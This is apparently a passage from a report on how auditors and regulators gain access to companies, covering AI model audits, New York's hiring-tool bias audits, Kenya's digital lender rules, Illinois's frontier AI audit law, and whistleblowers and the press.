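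### Access by invitation

Mwesigwa and colleagues describe how a researcher gets into companies that have no duty to admit one. A senior researcher at Moonshot contacted Mwesigwa on LinkedIn because of his earlier work on mobile money. The startups then gave him partial access, and one person he approached for an interview declined. A researcher invited this way can have frank conversations with staff, but the company decides which meetings the researcher sees.

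Auditors of AI models often have the same problem. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with 10 experts about such audits. Two pointed out that companies choose whether to give outside auditors access to their models. Three said that people judge auditors informally, by their reputation and impressions of their work. Three described tension between the time an evaluation needs and companies' wish to release models quickly. The sample is small, and the interviews record what experts said about audits, not what auditors did. But the point about access fits METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which Anthropic could redact the evidence.

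An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill may also judge it more gently. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) summarises the research on financial auditors, who have been studied more. Pressure from a superior moved auditors towards what the superior wanted, but in one experiment a colleague's advice to accept the client's figure had no significant effect. Pressure from clients worked only up to a point. Auditors who felt it more intensely proposed larger corrections to the accounts, and an intimidating client made auditors more sceptical.

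Financial incentives were more consistently harmful. Auditors were more lenient when they had an incentive to keep the client, and partners required fewer corrections when their pay depended on keeping clients. So an auditor who hopes for another contract may be less reliable than one whose client openly pressures them. A company that wants a credible audit could agree to a fixed term that it can't cut short, and the audit firm could pay its staff the same whether or not the client returns.

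Even an independent auditor may miss a deliberate lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws lessons from other kinds of audit, notes that audits have a poor record of detecting fraud. It recommends either stating openly that an audit doesn't cover some kinds of deception, or combining unusually deep access and intensive testing with strong penalties for misrepresentation. The interviews described above are better at revealing disagreement and self-deception than at exposing a well-organised conspiracy, because conspirators can agree on their answers and keep the subject out of the minutes.

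### New York's hiring audits

A law can require an audit, but the people being audited may still influence what it covers. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. For each race and gender category, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected category. The employer must publish the results.

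The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter invites 20 of them to an interview. The employer could say that the recruiter makes the decision. An auditor who watched the recruiter work might find that the recruiter opened only the top 50 applications, which means the software rejected the other 950.

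*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. That is very few for New York, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers use such tools. Some employers may have decided the law didn't apply to them, and others may have ignored it.

The rules also leave some choice about which data to use. They call for historical data from the tool's use, which in some circumstances can come from other employers, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers may not have collected applicants' demographic details. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, for an impact ratio of 30%/50%, or 0.60. It also rejects 80 women and 20 men who didn't state their gender. If the auditor could include them, the ratio would be 21.4%/45.5%, or 0.47.

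Auditors can add criteria too. The law requires only an analysis of the tool's effects on different groups, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues that auditors should also examine how the employer controls the risk of bias and sets priorities for reducing harm. An employer that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to hire a firm that only calculates ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. They work for a company that developed software for these audits, so they have both a commercial interest in how cities write such laws and direct experience of the difficulties.

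In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These instances are only potential non-compliance, and one company could account for several, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain.

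The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Job applicants who don't know that software screened them can't complain about it, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss the employers that disclose least. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings and says the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

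The city has a similar gap in its knowledge of its own software. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Kenya's digital lenders

Bank supervisors don't need an invitation to inspect a lender on site. Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders in 2022 and had licensed 281 by October 2026 (Kizito, 2026, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*). By August, these lenders had made 9.6 million loans worth KSh 165.1 billion.

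By early October 2026, the governor had published new regulations that replace the 2022 rules and also cover lenders that aren't digital. According to TechCabal's account of the proposals, lenders with at least KSh 20 million (about US$155,000) in capital, borrowings or loans would need a licence, and smaller ones would have to register. The full $20,000 on-site audit described above would cost a lender at that threshold 13% of its loan book.

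The draft rules of August 2025 (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025) would give inspectors access to a lender's premises, systems, books and records. Lenders' contracts with outside service providers would have to give the central bank access to the provider's systems and employees. A company like Moonshot, which sells scores to lenders, could therefore have to answer inspectors' questions about how it judged a model. The published rules differ from the draft in places, but the *Regulatory Impact Statement* from May (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026) still lists on-site inspection.

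Inspectors may not ask about a model's performance, though. The draft's rules on credit appraisal and risk management set no accuracy standard for scoring models. Kizito reports that the central bank's licensing reviews have focused on business models, consumer protection and the suitability of owners and managers. That focus is understandable, since Kenya started regulating these lenders in response to high charges, aggressive debt collection and misuse of personal data.

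The draft also lets each lender decide how late a loan must be before it counts as non-performing, so two lenders' rates may not be comparable. But the lender has to put the period in its loan agreements and give customers 30 days' notice of changes to their terms. An auditor could therefore find the old definition in a customer's contract even if the lender had deleted its own records.

The regulator can also change a default rate. Under the draft rules, a borrower's payment would cover interest first, then fees, then principal. The published rules appear to put principal first and interest last, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*. Suppose someone borrows 1,000 shillings, owes another 150 in interest and fees, and pays back 1,000. The draft order would leave 150 shillings of principal unpaid, while the published order would leave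 none. A lender that counts unpaid principal as default would report a default only under the draft order.

In its impact statement, the central bank expects no additional regulatory cost, but its analysis discusses banks, which the draft exempts. Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reports steep increases in lenders' fees. The regulator would also need about 51 full-time inspectors to visit all 281 lenders every year at 40 working days each, or about ten if it used a short version of the inspection that takes eight days.

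### Illinois and the AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law applies mainly to companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). From 2028 they must hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with the law and to assess their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

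The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes in redacted form (Wilson Sonsini). This is a large improvement on a voluntary review, where a company can refuse. But "materials" may not include interviews or access to meetings, so auditors should negotiate those before they sign a contract. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which again gives the auditor an incentive to please its client.

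The audit mainly covers the law's section on safety frameworks, and the auditor has to describe whether the developer complies with it (DLA Piper, 2026). But each developer writes its own framework. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards once AI doubles the pace of research. The developer later changes "doubles" to "triples", and then its pace reaches 2.5 times the old one. An auditor who reads only the current framework would find that the developer had kept its promise. To notice the change, the auditor has to read the earlier versions and ask who proposed the new threshold and what they knew at the time. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so auditors should be able to see what was withheld from the public.

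### Insiders and the press

Employees sometimes know about a changed metric years before an auditor arrives. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. Staff can also call a state hotline. The quarterly summaries show an auditor what directors had heard about a problem and when.

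Kenya's draft regulations would forbid lenders' current and former staff from revealing confidential information, except in the course of their duties and with the lender's written consent. A data scientist who told a journalist about a change to the definition of default might therefore break the rules.

Journalists don't need a company's permission to publish what they find. They revealed the UK police chiefs' reversal on face-matching thresholds, but more than a year after it happened.

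| Way in | Who controls access | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State auditor | The law | In New York, the Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and not the employers themselves |
| Bank supervisor | The law | Inspectors may have other priorities than a model's performance |
| Contract | The client and the auditor, within any legal minimum | The client chooses and pays the auditor |
| Voluntary review | The company | The company can limit what the auditor sees or publishes |
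| Whistleblower | An employee | One person may know only part of the story, and risks their job |
| Press | Sources and journalists | Publication can come long after the change |

A regulator can combine several of these. If a former employee reports that a lender dropped its pass mark in June, inspectors know which of the 281 lenders to visit and which minutes to ask for. They should still interview people who disagree with the informant, since the tip may be wrong.
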